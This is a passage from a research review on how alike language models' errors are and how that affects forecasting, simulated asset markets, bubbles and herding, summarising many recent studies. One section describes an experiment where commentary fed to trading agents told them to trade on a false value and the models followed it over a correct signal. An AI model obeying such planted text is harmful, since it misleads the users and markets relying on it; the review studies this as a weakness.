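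Newer models also resemble one another, with exceptions. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested how best to divide five forecasts per question among five models, using 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4 and an open OpenAI model they had trained further on forecasting questions. They scored all 101 permitted combinations, and the best used their own model twice and GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 once each.

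Aitchison and colleagues then removed each member of the team in turn and found the best team without it. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. Grok 4 was only third best on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the rest. The researchers picked the best team on the same 113 questions they scored it on and give no error margins, so the order of the models is more reliable than the sizes of the gains. Their own model was the second hardest to replace, which suggests that training a model to forecast can make its forecasts less like those of other models.

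### Preference training

The correlation of 0.70 comes from an experiment with simulated prediction markets, where traders bet on the answer to a question and the price shows the crowd's estimate. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, filled such a market with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. ("Monoculture" is the usual word for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop.)

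Each question came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and offered one right and one wrong answer. The copies traded in turn over three rounds. Each saw the current price, stated its confidence, and bet only if that confidence exceeded the price. An automatic formula raised the price of an answer as the copies bought it.

The ten-agent market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy answering alone. With 5 to 40 agents, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%, and the effective number of independent agents stayed between 1.4 and 1.5. Copies that answered separately still had a correlation of 0.59, so seeing one another's bets in the price doesn't explain much of the correlation among the agents.

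Begin and colleagues blame preference training, the part of alignment in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the one that raters preferred. They used a version of it called direct preference optimization, and compared models that developers had published both before and after this step:

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
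| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

Their explanation is that the training concentrates a model's probability on the kind of answer raters like best, so copies that used to give different answers then give the same one. The two Princeton versions differ only by this step, so comparing them isolates its effect. But the Princeton starting model was hardly better than guessing, and guesses don't correlate, so the Tulu figures are the better estimate.

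But the table compares copies of one model. These differ only because the model picks its words partly at random, so their correlation measures how consistently it answers a given question. A model that always gives the same answer has a correlation of 1 with itself, while one that answers at random has a correlation of 0 and is useless. When Begin and colleagues raised the randomness setting of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.3 to 1.5, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.21, and accuracy fell from 71% to 62%. In all three rows of the table, the more consistent model was also more accurate.

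This correlation is the relevant one for a market in which everyone uses the same model, but it does not show that preference training makes different companies' models alike. Across Llama, Qwen2.5, Mistral and GLM-4 models of similar size, the correlation was 0.40, and the experiment covered only the finished versions. Measuring the same four before and after preference training would settle the question. The evidence so far supports only the narrower claim that preference training removes much of the variety a single model could have supplied.

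Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44 without losing accuracy. Mixing model families reduced it only slightly more. Even at 0.44, ten agents provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

### Shared mistakes or hard questions

The largest comparisons of different models use exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even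 when they came from different companies.

Two models can make the same errors without copying from each other, because some questions are hard for everybody and some wrong answers are tempting. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. Now suppose that 70% of the questions are easy, with each model right 95% of the time, and the rest are hard, with each right 45% of the time. Each model's overall accuracy is still 80%, but they would both be right or both be wrong on about 79% of questions, even if their errors were independent within each group.

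Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that allows for question difficulty, including how tempting each wrong answer is. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so it treats a mistake that all the models share as a sign of a hard question. When the researchers applied it to OpenAI's models alone, those models appeared unrelated, and the correlation among them emerged only as other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure where it is strongest, and that the leaderboards can't show whether monoculture or question difficulty explains the agreement.

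This matters for deciding what caused the errors but does not affect the floor. Either way, the correlation among models has to be compared with the correlation among humans on the same questions.

The average correlation between models' errors, even when measured correctly, can understate the risk that all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated. If either one or all three are wrong on each question, and the four possible patterns are equally common, all three fail together 25% of the time. If either none or exactly two are wrong on each question, again with four equally common patterns, the three models never all fail together.

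Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that language models all fail together more often than their pairwise correlations predict. He tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Seventeen is a small number of cases, but the excess also appeared in computer code. The effective number describes an average day, so it can be a poor guide to the rare day when every model is wrong.

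### Seven models as traders

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested trading decisions instead of exam questions. They gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, which varied in the gap between price and fundamental value, the recent trend, volatility, and analysts' views. They ran every scenario five times and averaged each model's trades.

They then split each trade into two parts. The corrective part is what a regression on the gap between value and price predicts, such as buying when the price is $100 and the value is $120. They call the rest non-corrective. For each of the 21 pairs among the seven models, they calculated the correlation between the non-corrective parts.

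Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated. Ross and colleagues measured capability with two general scores, neither about finance: MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and Elo ratings from a site where users vote for the better of two answers. A pair's average score on either measure predicted its correlation (t = 4.88 for MMLU-Pro and 3.94 for Elo). Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

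A single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. The ratio implies an average correlation of about 0.48 between models, so averaging them could never reduce variance more than averaging about 2.1 independent ones. By the formula, averaging seven models gives a variance of about 0.012, so seven models achieve most of the possible reduction.

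The link with capability is less secure than the t-values suggest. The 21 pairs are drawn from seven models, each of which appears in six pairs, so one unusual model affects more than a quarter of the data. An ordinary regression treats the pairs as 21 separate pieces of evidence when there are only seven. A fairer test would repeatedly shuffle the capability scores among the seven models and count how often a link this strong appears by chance. Capability rankings also depend on the measure. Among the eight models that Ross and colleagues list, gpt-5.4-nano ranks seventh on MMLU-Pro and third on Elo.

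The finding about companies is weaker still. The list contains two models from each of four companies, and the panel used seven of the eight, so only three of the 21 pairs shared a developer. With so few pairs, the panel could easily miss a company effect. Kim and colleagues found one among 349 models and among 71, but no significant one in a test with 20.

It is also unclear whether the shared behaviour is a mistake. The non-corrective part includes any reaction to volatility, the trend or analysts' views. Two competent traders would both buy less when a price is volatile, and the method would count that as correlated non-corrective behaviour. The correlation may rise with capability because strong models respond to such details consistently, while weak ones respond at random. Ross and colleagues accept that non-corrective trades can be well reasoned.

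Finally, the floor is the correlation $r$ times the variance $s^2$, and the regressions cover only $r$. If a better model raised the correlation from 0.4 to 0.6 but cut the variance from 0.030 to 0.015, the floor would fall from 0.012 to 0.009. Ross and colleagues say that capability could affect both quantities, but they don't report how the variance changes with capability. The panel experiment therefore supports the paper's title less than it supports the claim that better models behave more alike.

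### A simulated market and a false story

Ross and colleagues built a 100-round market for one asset to see how such behaviour affects prices. The asset's fundamental value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and dropped to 90 in round 66. Some traders were language models, which received recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy signal of the value. The others were noise traders, which bought and sold random amounts. After each round, the price moved in proportion to net purchases per trader.

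The price moved closer to the value as language models replaced more of the noise traders. With language models only, the tracking error (the average distance between price and value) was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models with higher capability scores had larger errors, which Ross and colleagues attribute to the size of the trades. Gemini bought the most per dollar of mispricing and Sonnet the least.

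This part of the experiment is an easy test, because the models received an estimate of the right price and had to trade towards it against uninformed opponents. The result shows that correlated traders can help a market when the information they share is good.

In the other condition, every agent read eight pieces of commentary in every round, all saying that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. Tracking error rose with each additional language model, and at full participation it reached five to seven times that of a market with noise traders alone. The share of orders that moved the price towards its value fell from 100% under neutral commentary to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

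But the commentary also instructed the agents to trade on the lower estimate. When the value jumped to 120, an agent that followed the instruction would have put it at about 92 to 96. With the price still near 100, it would sell an asset that was worth buying. Following the instruction is therefore enough to produce a large tracking error. The experiment shows that accompanying text can make these models disregard a correct signal. That is a weakness in a trader that reads the news, but it is different from making the same mistakes unprompted.

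The design also can't separate the effect of a shared story from the effect of a false one, because every agent heard the same falsehood. Ross and colleagues could have given each agent a different false story, some overstating the share's value and some understating it. If the price had then stayed near that value, sharing would be the cause of the mispricing. Each market also contained only one model family, so nobody knows whether a mixture would have resisted better. There was no comparison with people, who might also sell if every source they read called a share overpriced. Experiments in which language models trade without such a script, and sometimes produce bubbles, give a better idea of how the models behave on their own.

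### Alike even when differing pays

Similarity between models would matter less if they could behave differently when that was profitable. Traders often have an incentive to differ, because acting on a forecast that everyone else has already traded on earns nothing.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested this with 16 language models and 301 people. The task was to name something, such as a city, a colour or a month. One group simply had to give a valid answer. Another earned a reward for matching a randomly chosen partner, and a third for not matching. The table gives the percentage of pairs whose answers matched:

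| Pairs | No incentive | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Ballestero and colleagues use "primary monoculture" for the similarity agents show without any incentive, and "strategic monoculture" for the adjustment they make when an incentive rewards matching or differing. The models adjusted in the right direction, but when they were rewarded for differing, two copies of one model still matched almost seven times as often as two people did.

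Models varied widely around the average. Copies of Gemma3-27B matched 93% of the time when they should have differed, compared with 11% for copies of DeepSeek-R1 and 12% for copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model did worse than people, though the best came close.

The models' written reasoning usually included the right idea of picking something obscure, but copies of one model tend to think of the same obscure thing. Models matched less often when the researchers had each one list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. With this procedure, copies matched 12% of the time and different models 3%. Giving the models varied human identities also helped copies to differ, but they still matched more often than people did.

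Naming a city is very different from forecasting inflation, and giving the same answer as another player isn't an error. The people also played for a $1 bonus, while the models only read about a reward. Still, the results suggest that telling trading agents to be original won't be enough to make their answers differ, and that using different models helps more.

### Why everyone might still choose the same model

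*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a hiring example to show why users may not seek variety even when it is valuable. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of those made by the other firm's evaluator, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

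They prove that, under two fairly natural conditions on the rankings, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that each firm does better to use, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would be better off if both used people.

The proof starts from a firm whose rival already uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is only as accurate as a person, the firm prefers its own evaluator, because an independent second look at the candidates is worth more than the algorithm's second choice. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent. But switching would hurt its rival, because a firm with a better ranking takes a better candidate whenever it chooses first and leaves a worse one for its rival. If both firms switch, each is harmed by the other's switch. Making the algorithm slightly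 more accurate gives each firm a definite reason to switch, while most of the harm remains.

Ballestero and colleagues use a hiring example to measure the benefit of independent sources. Half the applicants are good, two firms together hire half of all applicants, and each firm judges them from either CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative. If both firms read CVs, 69% of the people they hire are good, compared with 73% if one reads CVs and the other reads letters, because a good applicant with a misleading CV gets another chance at the second firm. In this example, a shared source would need about 18% less noise than the separate ones to match their result.

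Someone choosing a forecasting model faces a similar decision. Each user naturally chooses the most accurate model, but when many choose the same one, their errors become less independent. This hurts everyone who relies on the average forecast or on a price that reflects it. The comparison is loose, since firms in the hiring example compete for candidates, while traders compete for mispriced assets.

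The damage has a limit, at least in hiring. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) extend the example to any number of firms and sources of advice. They prove that when each firm chooses its source selfishly, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible arrangement would achieve, and the loss can be much smaller than half. The proof requires every source to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than to reverse them. If the advice is systematically wrong, as the commentary was in the simulated market, the limit does not apply.

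## Markets populated by language models in the laboratory

Investors' forecasts of a share price help to set that price. If enough investors make the same mistake, the price moves towards their forecast, and for a while they look right. Economists have long studied this feedback by paying people to forecast or trade in small artificial markets, and some now run the same experiments with language models.

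### A price made of forecasts

Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments*, put people in groups of six. Each person advised a pension fund that could buy a share or leave its money in the bank at 5% interest per period, and had to forecast the share price for 50 periods. Higher forecasts made the funds buy more, and a computer set the price by a fixed rule:

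$$p_t = \frac{\bar{p}^{\,e}_{t+1} + 3}{1.05}$$

Here $p_t$ is the current price, $\bar{p}^{\,e}_{t+1}$ is the average of the six forecasts for the next period, and 3 is the average dividend. The funds pay the present value of the average forecast plus the average dividend.

The participants did not know the pricing rule, but they could work out the fundamental value from the interest rate and the average dividend, which they were told. At 5% interest, a bank deposit of 60 earns 3 per period, the same as the share pays on average, so the share is worth 60. If all six forecast 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60 and every forecast is correct. If all six keep forecasting 100, the price is 103/1.05, or about 98. They overestimate the share's value by 40 but miss its price by only 1.9, because their high forecasts raise the price.

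The payments also rewarded agreement. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, a miss of 1.9 earned 1,204, and a miss of 7 or more earned nothing. A forecaster who predicted 60 while the other five predicted 100 would miss by about 32 and earn nothing.

Following a trend can push the price much further. Suppose the last two prices were 65 and 70. Participants forecast two periods beyond the last price they know, so a straight-line projection adds the latest rise of 5 twice and gives 80. If all six do this, the next price is 83/1.05 = 79. That is a rise of 9, which makes the next projection steeper. The following prices are 95 and 125. If they add the latest rise only once, the price goes to 74, 78 and 80, and the trend soon dies out. A small difference in how strongly people extrapolate decides whether a bubble forms.

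Hommes and colleagues rejected forecasts above 1,000, and told participants about this limit only if they tried to exceed it. The price therefore can't go above 1,003/1.05 = 955. When the price gets there it stops rising, trend-followers have no trend to follow, and the price crashes. Five of the six human groups produced a bubble. Hommes and colleagues attributed the bubbles to trend-chasing, and found that members of a group tended to settle on the same way of forecasting.

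Early tests with language models produced calmer markets. In spring 2024, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in two markets from a related experiment (*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, 2025). The first used the rule above plus a little random noise. In the second, high forecasts lowered the price, as when farmers who expect a high price grow too much. If everyone forecasts 100 in that market, the price is about 22, so the mistake is obvious. The models' forecasts there swung above and below 60 and settled quickly at that level, whereas in the first market they approached it slowly. People behave in broadly the same way, though copies of a model varied less in their strategies.

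### Fifteen models, one at a time

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2008 experiment with 15 language models, using nearly the same instructions. They filled each market with six copies of one model and ran each model's market 6 to 20 times. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. They also tested each forecaster for bias by regressing the actual prices on its forecasts. For an unbiased forecaster, the constant should be 0 and the slope 1.

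The table shows the human groups and ten of the models. Overpricing is the average gap between the price and 60, as a percentage of 60.

| Forecasters | Runs with a bubble | Average overpricing | Average peak price | Biased forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 617% | 913 | 83% |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 608% | 954 | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 325% | 919 | 75% |
| People | 83% | 240% | 790 | 69% |
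| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 212% | 428 | 40% |
| o3 | 100% | 142% | 810 | 22% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 26% | 95 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 66 | 81% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 1% | 61 | 25% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0% | 0% | 60 | 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 0% | 60 | 0% |

Five models formed bubbles: o3 and o3-mini from OpenAI, two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, and OLMO-Think, a small model from the research institute Ai2. Three models, GPT-5 Mini and the two Gemini models, stayed at or very near 60. The other seven, including GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1, formed no bubbles, but at least 79% of their forecasters were biased. The bias was sometimes tiny. GPT-4.1's prices averaged 60, and the middle half of them spanned only 3.4.

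Qwen3-14B resembled the human groups most closely, but its bubbles peaked sooner and shrank more slowly. They took about 7 periods to reach their peak, compared with 16 for people, and about 9 periods to lose half their height, compared with 3.

A price can also rise above 60 without anyone making a mistake. If the excess over 60 grows by exactly 5% per period, every forecast comes true, and the share earns as much as money in the bank. Economists call this a rational bubble. Saxena and colleagues tested whether each bubble grew significantly faster than that. Nearly all of Qwen3-14B's did, but only 17% of o3's. The test probably had too few periods per bubble to detect that o3's bubbles also grew too fast to be rational. On average, o3's price peaked at 810 after about eight periods, whereas an excess of 40 growing by 5% per period would reach only 59 in that time.

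### Why middling models were the most dangerous

Saxena and colleagues looked for what the bubble-forming models had in common. They measured capability by averaging scores on three public tests of reasoning, mathematics and scientific programming. To measure aggressiveness, they showed every model the same gently accelerating prices and asked for a forecast two periods ahead.

Models with low capability extrapolated cautiously and formed no bubbles. Highly capable models generally forecast 60 in the market, even if they had extrapolated aggressively in the test. Models of intermediate capability that extrapolated aggressively produced the bubbles.

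The explanation is that a large bubble takes some skill, because forecasters have to notice that the price rises are themselves growing and project that growth forward. Weak models don't do this. Strong models calculate the share's fundamental value, 3/0.05, and don't extrapolate the price rises. Middling models can fit a curve to the prices but don't calculate the fundamental value. The forecasters' written justifications support this explanation. In runs with bubbles, they often used curved projections and rarely mentioned the fundamental value.

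An experiment on Qwen3-14B gives stronger evidence, because a user can switch the model's step-by-step reasoning on or off without changing anything else. Reasoning made this model's market less stable. All 20 runs with reasoning on produced a bubble, while none of the 40 runs with it off did, although 90% of the forecasters were still biased. When the researchers kept reasoning off but told the model to pay attention to accelerating trends, 52% of 40 runs produced a bubble.

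The wider pattern is based on only 15 models, and o3 does not fit it well. Saxena and colleagues class o3 as a frontier or near-frontier model, yet it formed a bubble in all six runs.

The models may also have relied on memory of the original experiment. When the researchers showed them the instructions, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash identified the original paper. Gemini-2.5-Flash didn't, but it knew the main finding. So all three models that stayed near 60 knew something about the experiment. Saxena and colleagues point out that no model reproduced the human results exactly, and that the models guessed a peak of roughly 100 to 300 when the real one was near 1,000. The models were therefore probably not copying the human results, but some may have remembered the standard solution, which would make them look more rational than they would be in a new market.

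### Six different models in one market

When each model traded with copies of itself, only Qwen3-32B was inconsistent, sometimes forming bubbles and sometimes not. Saxena and colleagues then built a market with six models: two that had always formed bubbles (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think), two that had kept prices near 60 (Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini), and two that fell in between (Google's Gemma and R1-Llama, a small Llama model).

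Of the 50 runs of this market, 26 produced a bubble, 15 stayed calm throughout, and nine had noticeable swings but no bubble. In six of the 26 bubble runs, the first half was fairly calm and the large price movements came in the second half.

Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of this variety. When the researchers lowered the randomness setting from 1.0 to 0.3, 11 of 20 runs still produced a bubble.

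Two trend-following models could not have caused these bubbles alone. If Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had always forecast the fundamental value of 60, the average forecast could not have exceeded 687, even with the other four forecasts at the limit of 1,000, and the price could not have exceeded about 657. Prices went well above that, so at least one of the two must have forecast more than 60.

### Joining the trend

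To see how that happened, Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini-3-Flash or one GPT-5 Mini in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both began by forecasting 60 and then abandoned that forecast because of how forecasters were paid. If the other five forecast 300 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is 263/1.05, or about 250. The sixth forecaster lowers the price by 38 but misses it by 190, so it earns nothing.

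The two models followed the trend in different ways. GPT-5 Mini first blended the fundamental value with the trend and later switched to pure extrapolation. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict what the other forecasters would predict and based its own forecast on that. The table shows the average results, with a market of six Qwen3-14B copies for comparison:

| Sixth forecaster | Its earnings per period | Earnings of each Qwen3-14B | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to lose half the peak |
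|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |

Gemini-3-Flash earned more than the trend-followers around it and made the bubbles sharper. GPT-5 Mini slowed the bubbles down but earned less than the traders around it. Neither prevented a bubble in any run. If users choose models by their earnings, these results suggest that they will choose the one that makes prices less stable. Gemini-3-Flash's advantage may be smaller outside this experiment, though, because it sometimes referred to the price rule, which the researchers had not given it, so some of its points may have come from prior knowledge of the experiment.

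People also switch between value and trend. In an earlier experiment that Saxena and colleagues cite, one participant forecast the fundamental price for four periods and then began to follow the trend. Gusella and Vicario (2025), in *Generative Agents and Expectations*, found something similar in GPT-4o mini without any market feedback. They gave the model the S&P 500's current and previous monthly prices and an estimate of the index's fundamental value, and asked how likely it was to use each approach. It favoured value in the early 1990s and trends before the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis. They did not give it the dates, but it may have recognised the index levels. On artificial prices, which it could not have recognised, it leaned towards value.

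### Why an earlier study found calmer markets

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, found that language models kept prices much closer to fundamental value than people did. In their market, 20 traders each started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and could buy and sell shares for 30 rounds. Cash earned 5% per round and a share paid 0.7 per round on average, so a share's fundamental value was 0.7/0.05 = 14. At the end, the researchers bought back every share for 14.

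The experiment tested six models, with three markets for each model and 20 copies of the model in each market, and compared them with 19 human markets. The price was typically 0.7 away from 14 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 away with GPT-4o, while the average human price was typically about 21 away. Some of the other models' prices were further from 14 than these two, but none was nearly as far as the human average. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, GPT-3.5's price kept rising without a crash, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell well below 14.

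One reason for the difference from *Machine Spirits* is that a trader in this market can profit from knowing the share's value. If the price is 20, someone who sells a share earns 1.00 per round in interest on the money, compared with an average dividend of 0.70, and avoids losing 6 when the researchers buy the share back for 14. Nobody sells anything in the 2008 design, so a participant who knows the share is overpriced earns points only by predicting what the others will do.

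The instructions also made the value easier to find. Henning and colleagues told the traders they would receive 14 per share at the end and warned them about buying above that price. In the 2008 design, participants had to calculate the value themselves, and there was no final payment. But the design can't be the whole explanation, because the models made better use of the same information than people in the 2025 study, who still produced large bubbles.

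The choice of models matters too, and no model appears in both studies. Ouyang and Sui (2026) help separate the two explanations in *Dissecting AI Trading*, which tests 14 models in nearly the same trading market that Henning and colleagues used. The price almost never left 14 with DeepSeek V3, while it was typically more than 10 away with GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model of the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, priced the share almost exactly right. Averaged over all the models, the price rose above 14 early and then fell back, as in human experiments.

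In this study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o produced prices that were typically 4.3 and 5.3 away from 14, about six times as far as in the 2025 study, although the prompt stated that the share was worth exactly 14. Ouyang and Sui used 20 rounds instead of 30 and worded the prompt differently. If these changes caused the difference, a model's good performance in one laboratory market is weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

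Ouyang and Sui also examined why the prices rose. After a 10% rise in the latest round, agents raised their forecast of the return over the next ten rounds by about 4 to 6 percentage points, although the share's value never changed. They also traded on their forecasts more readily than human investors do. When the price was above 14, agents more often wrote in their notes that they were buying an overpriced share to sell it later at a higher price, so knowing the value is not enough to stop a trader from joining a bubble.

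The average price depended heavily on the prompt. It was 17.0 with the standard prompt, 14.7 when Ouyang and Sui told every agent to rely on fundamentals instead of extrapolating, and 22.3 when they told every agent to chase momentum. The instruction to rely on fundamentals worked better than the warnings about extrapolation that other researchers gave to models forecasting real stocks. But the true value in this market was a known constant that a prompt could refer to, which is not possible for a real company.

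The 2025 result also doesn't carry over to a more basic kind of market. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested language models in a double auction, where buyers and sellers of a good both call out prices until they agree. The economist Vernon Smith ran this experiment with people in 1962. Markets of language models were worse than human markets at settling on the price where supply equals demand.

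### Whether a mixture of models is safer

The experiments only partly support the idea that a market with many models is safer because different models' errors are less alike than those of copies of one model. In *Machine Spirits*, the mixed market formed bubbles in 52% of runs. Markets of only Qwen3-14B or only OLMO-Think formed a bubble in every run, while markets of copies of any of the other four models never did. Choosing one of these six models at random and giving it to everyone would therefore produce a bubble a third of the time, less often than in the mixed market.

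The trading markets show a similar blend. Henning and colleagues put four copies of each of their six models in one market and ran it three times. Prices stayed near 14 in two runs, and the third produced a bubble, though smaller than people usually produce. Ouyang and Sui paired models, with 12 copies of each. The mean squared distance of prices from 14 was 106 when GPT-4o Mini traded only with copies of itself and 53 in its mixed markets. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 0.05 to 8.3. Mixing lowered this distance on average across the 14 models but raised it for eight of them.

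The case for diversity comes from averaging, and it assumes that each forecaster's error is fixed before the average is taken. In a market, forecasters see the price and respond to it. Two models that would have disagreed about the value of a share may both follow its trend once the price has moved, and their errors are then in the same direction. In the mixed market of *Machine Spirits*, the squared error of the average forecast was 41% of the typical forecaster's squared error. It would have been about 17% if the six models' errors had been independent. Diversity helps only to the extent that the models keep making different forecasts while they trade, and the payments in this market discouraged them from doing so.

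### What six forecasters can't show

Each forecaster in the 2008 design controls a sixth of the price, so the whole market moves when one model changes its strategy. A single trader in a large market has much less influence, but thousands of users of the same model might act together as one large trader. The experiments do not show how large such a group must be to start a bubble. Saxena and colleagues got varied results from only one of the mixtures they tested, since every market with five copies of Qwen3-14B produced a bubble. They conclude only that some mixed markets are unpredictable.

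The design encourages bubbles because the price depends entirely on a short-term forecast and nobody can make money by betting against the crowd. Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra (2021), in *Asset price volatility and investment horizons*, ran a similar experiment with people and varied how far ahead investors planned. With short horizons, participants settled on self-fulfilling trend forecasts that could lead to large bubbles, which did not form when horizons were longer. If language models respond in the same way, a market where they invest for years would be calmer than one where they trade daily, but Saxena and colleagues did not vary the horizon.

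The share's value doesn't change in these markets either, no news arrives, and every forecaster has the same public information. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, where the value did change, language models improved prices until all the models read the same false commentary. The payments also don't create the race to get out first that occurs in a run on a bank or an investment fund.

None of these studies put people and language models in the same market. Bubbles burst faster in markets of people than in markets of Qwen3-14B, and the presence of GPT-5 Mini slowed a bubble while that of Gemini-3-Flash sharpened it, so adding models to a human market could either slow or sharpen a bubble.

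## Experiments on herding and fund withdrawals

Traders may all sell at once because they are copying one another or because each has reached the same conclusion alone. Only copying is herding in the strict sense, where a trader sets aside her own information and does what others do. Economists sometimes call the other case spurious herding because it looks the same in trading records, though it can include traders who always ignore the crowd.

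Central-bank economists have run two experiments that test how language models respond to other investors. In one, the models act as traders who see earlier trades and can copy them. In the other, they act as investors who decide whether to pull their money out of a fund, knowing that others may do so too.

### Private signals and public trades

Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a herding experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London and reported in 2009. (Hansen, then at the Federal Reserve like Lee, also led the study that simulated the Survey of Professional Forecasters.)

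Groups of eight traded a share that was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader could receive a private signal, white or blue. The signal was white 70% of the time if the share was worth 100, and blue 70% of the time if it was worth 0. In each of eight rounds, everyone decided what she would do if she saw a white signal or a blue one. The computer then picked one person who had not yet traded, showed her a signal and carried out her decision. The others saw the trade but not the signal.

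The computer also set the price, in two versions of the experiment. In the responsive version, it set prices as if every trader had a signal and was acting on it. The price started at 50 and rose to 70 after one purchase. If the next trader gets a blue signal, it cancels out the white signal that the first buyer presumably had, so she values the share at 50 and should sell at 70. With a white signal, she values it at 84.5 and should buy. Following the signal is always best in this version, because the price already reflects what earlier trades revealed.

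In the sluggish version, the computer assumed an 86% chance that any trade came from someone acting at random, so two purchases raised the price only to 58. The traders knew that 95% of trades came from people with signals. After two purchases, a trader with a blue signal should therefore value the share at about 69 and buy it despite that signal. Copying is then the most profitable choice, which economists call optimal herding.

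### Language models against finance professionals

Hansen and Lee tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, using 32 copies of one model at a time, and averaged the results:

| What the trader would do | People, responsive price | LLMs, responsive price | People, sluggish price | LLMs, sluggish price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal, whichever it is | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
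| Trade on one signal, stay out on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Make the same trade on either signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Stay out on either signal | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Trade against the signal | 3% | 0% | under 1% | 0% |

The models never herded in either version. When they made the same trade whichever signal they received, they always traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee estimate that the professionals did not herd much either, doing so in about 5% of decisions with the responsive price and 6% with the sluggish one. Much of the gap between people and models comes from people who stayed out of the market.

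The models also varied around the average. With the responsive price, Llama 3 followed its signal 98% of the time and Claude 3.7 71%, but Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro did so only 37% and 38% of the time, less often than the professionals.

### One fixed rule again

Hansen and Lee call following the signal "rational", but the price adjusted so slowly that this was often a mistake. In one example from a seventh round, the earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and stayed out once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that the share was worth 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. It based those values on the signal alone. With the earlier trades included, the share was worth 96 on white and 83 on blue, so selling at 62 on a blue signal would lose 21 on average, and buying would gain 21.

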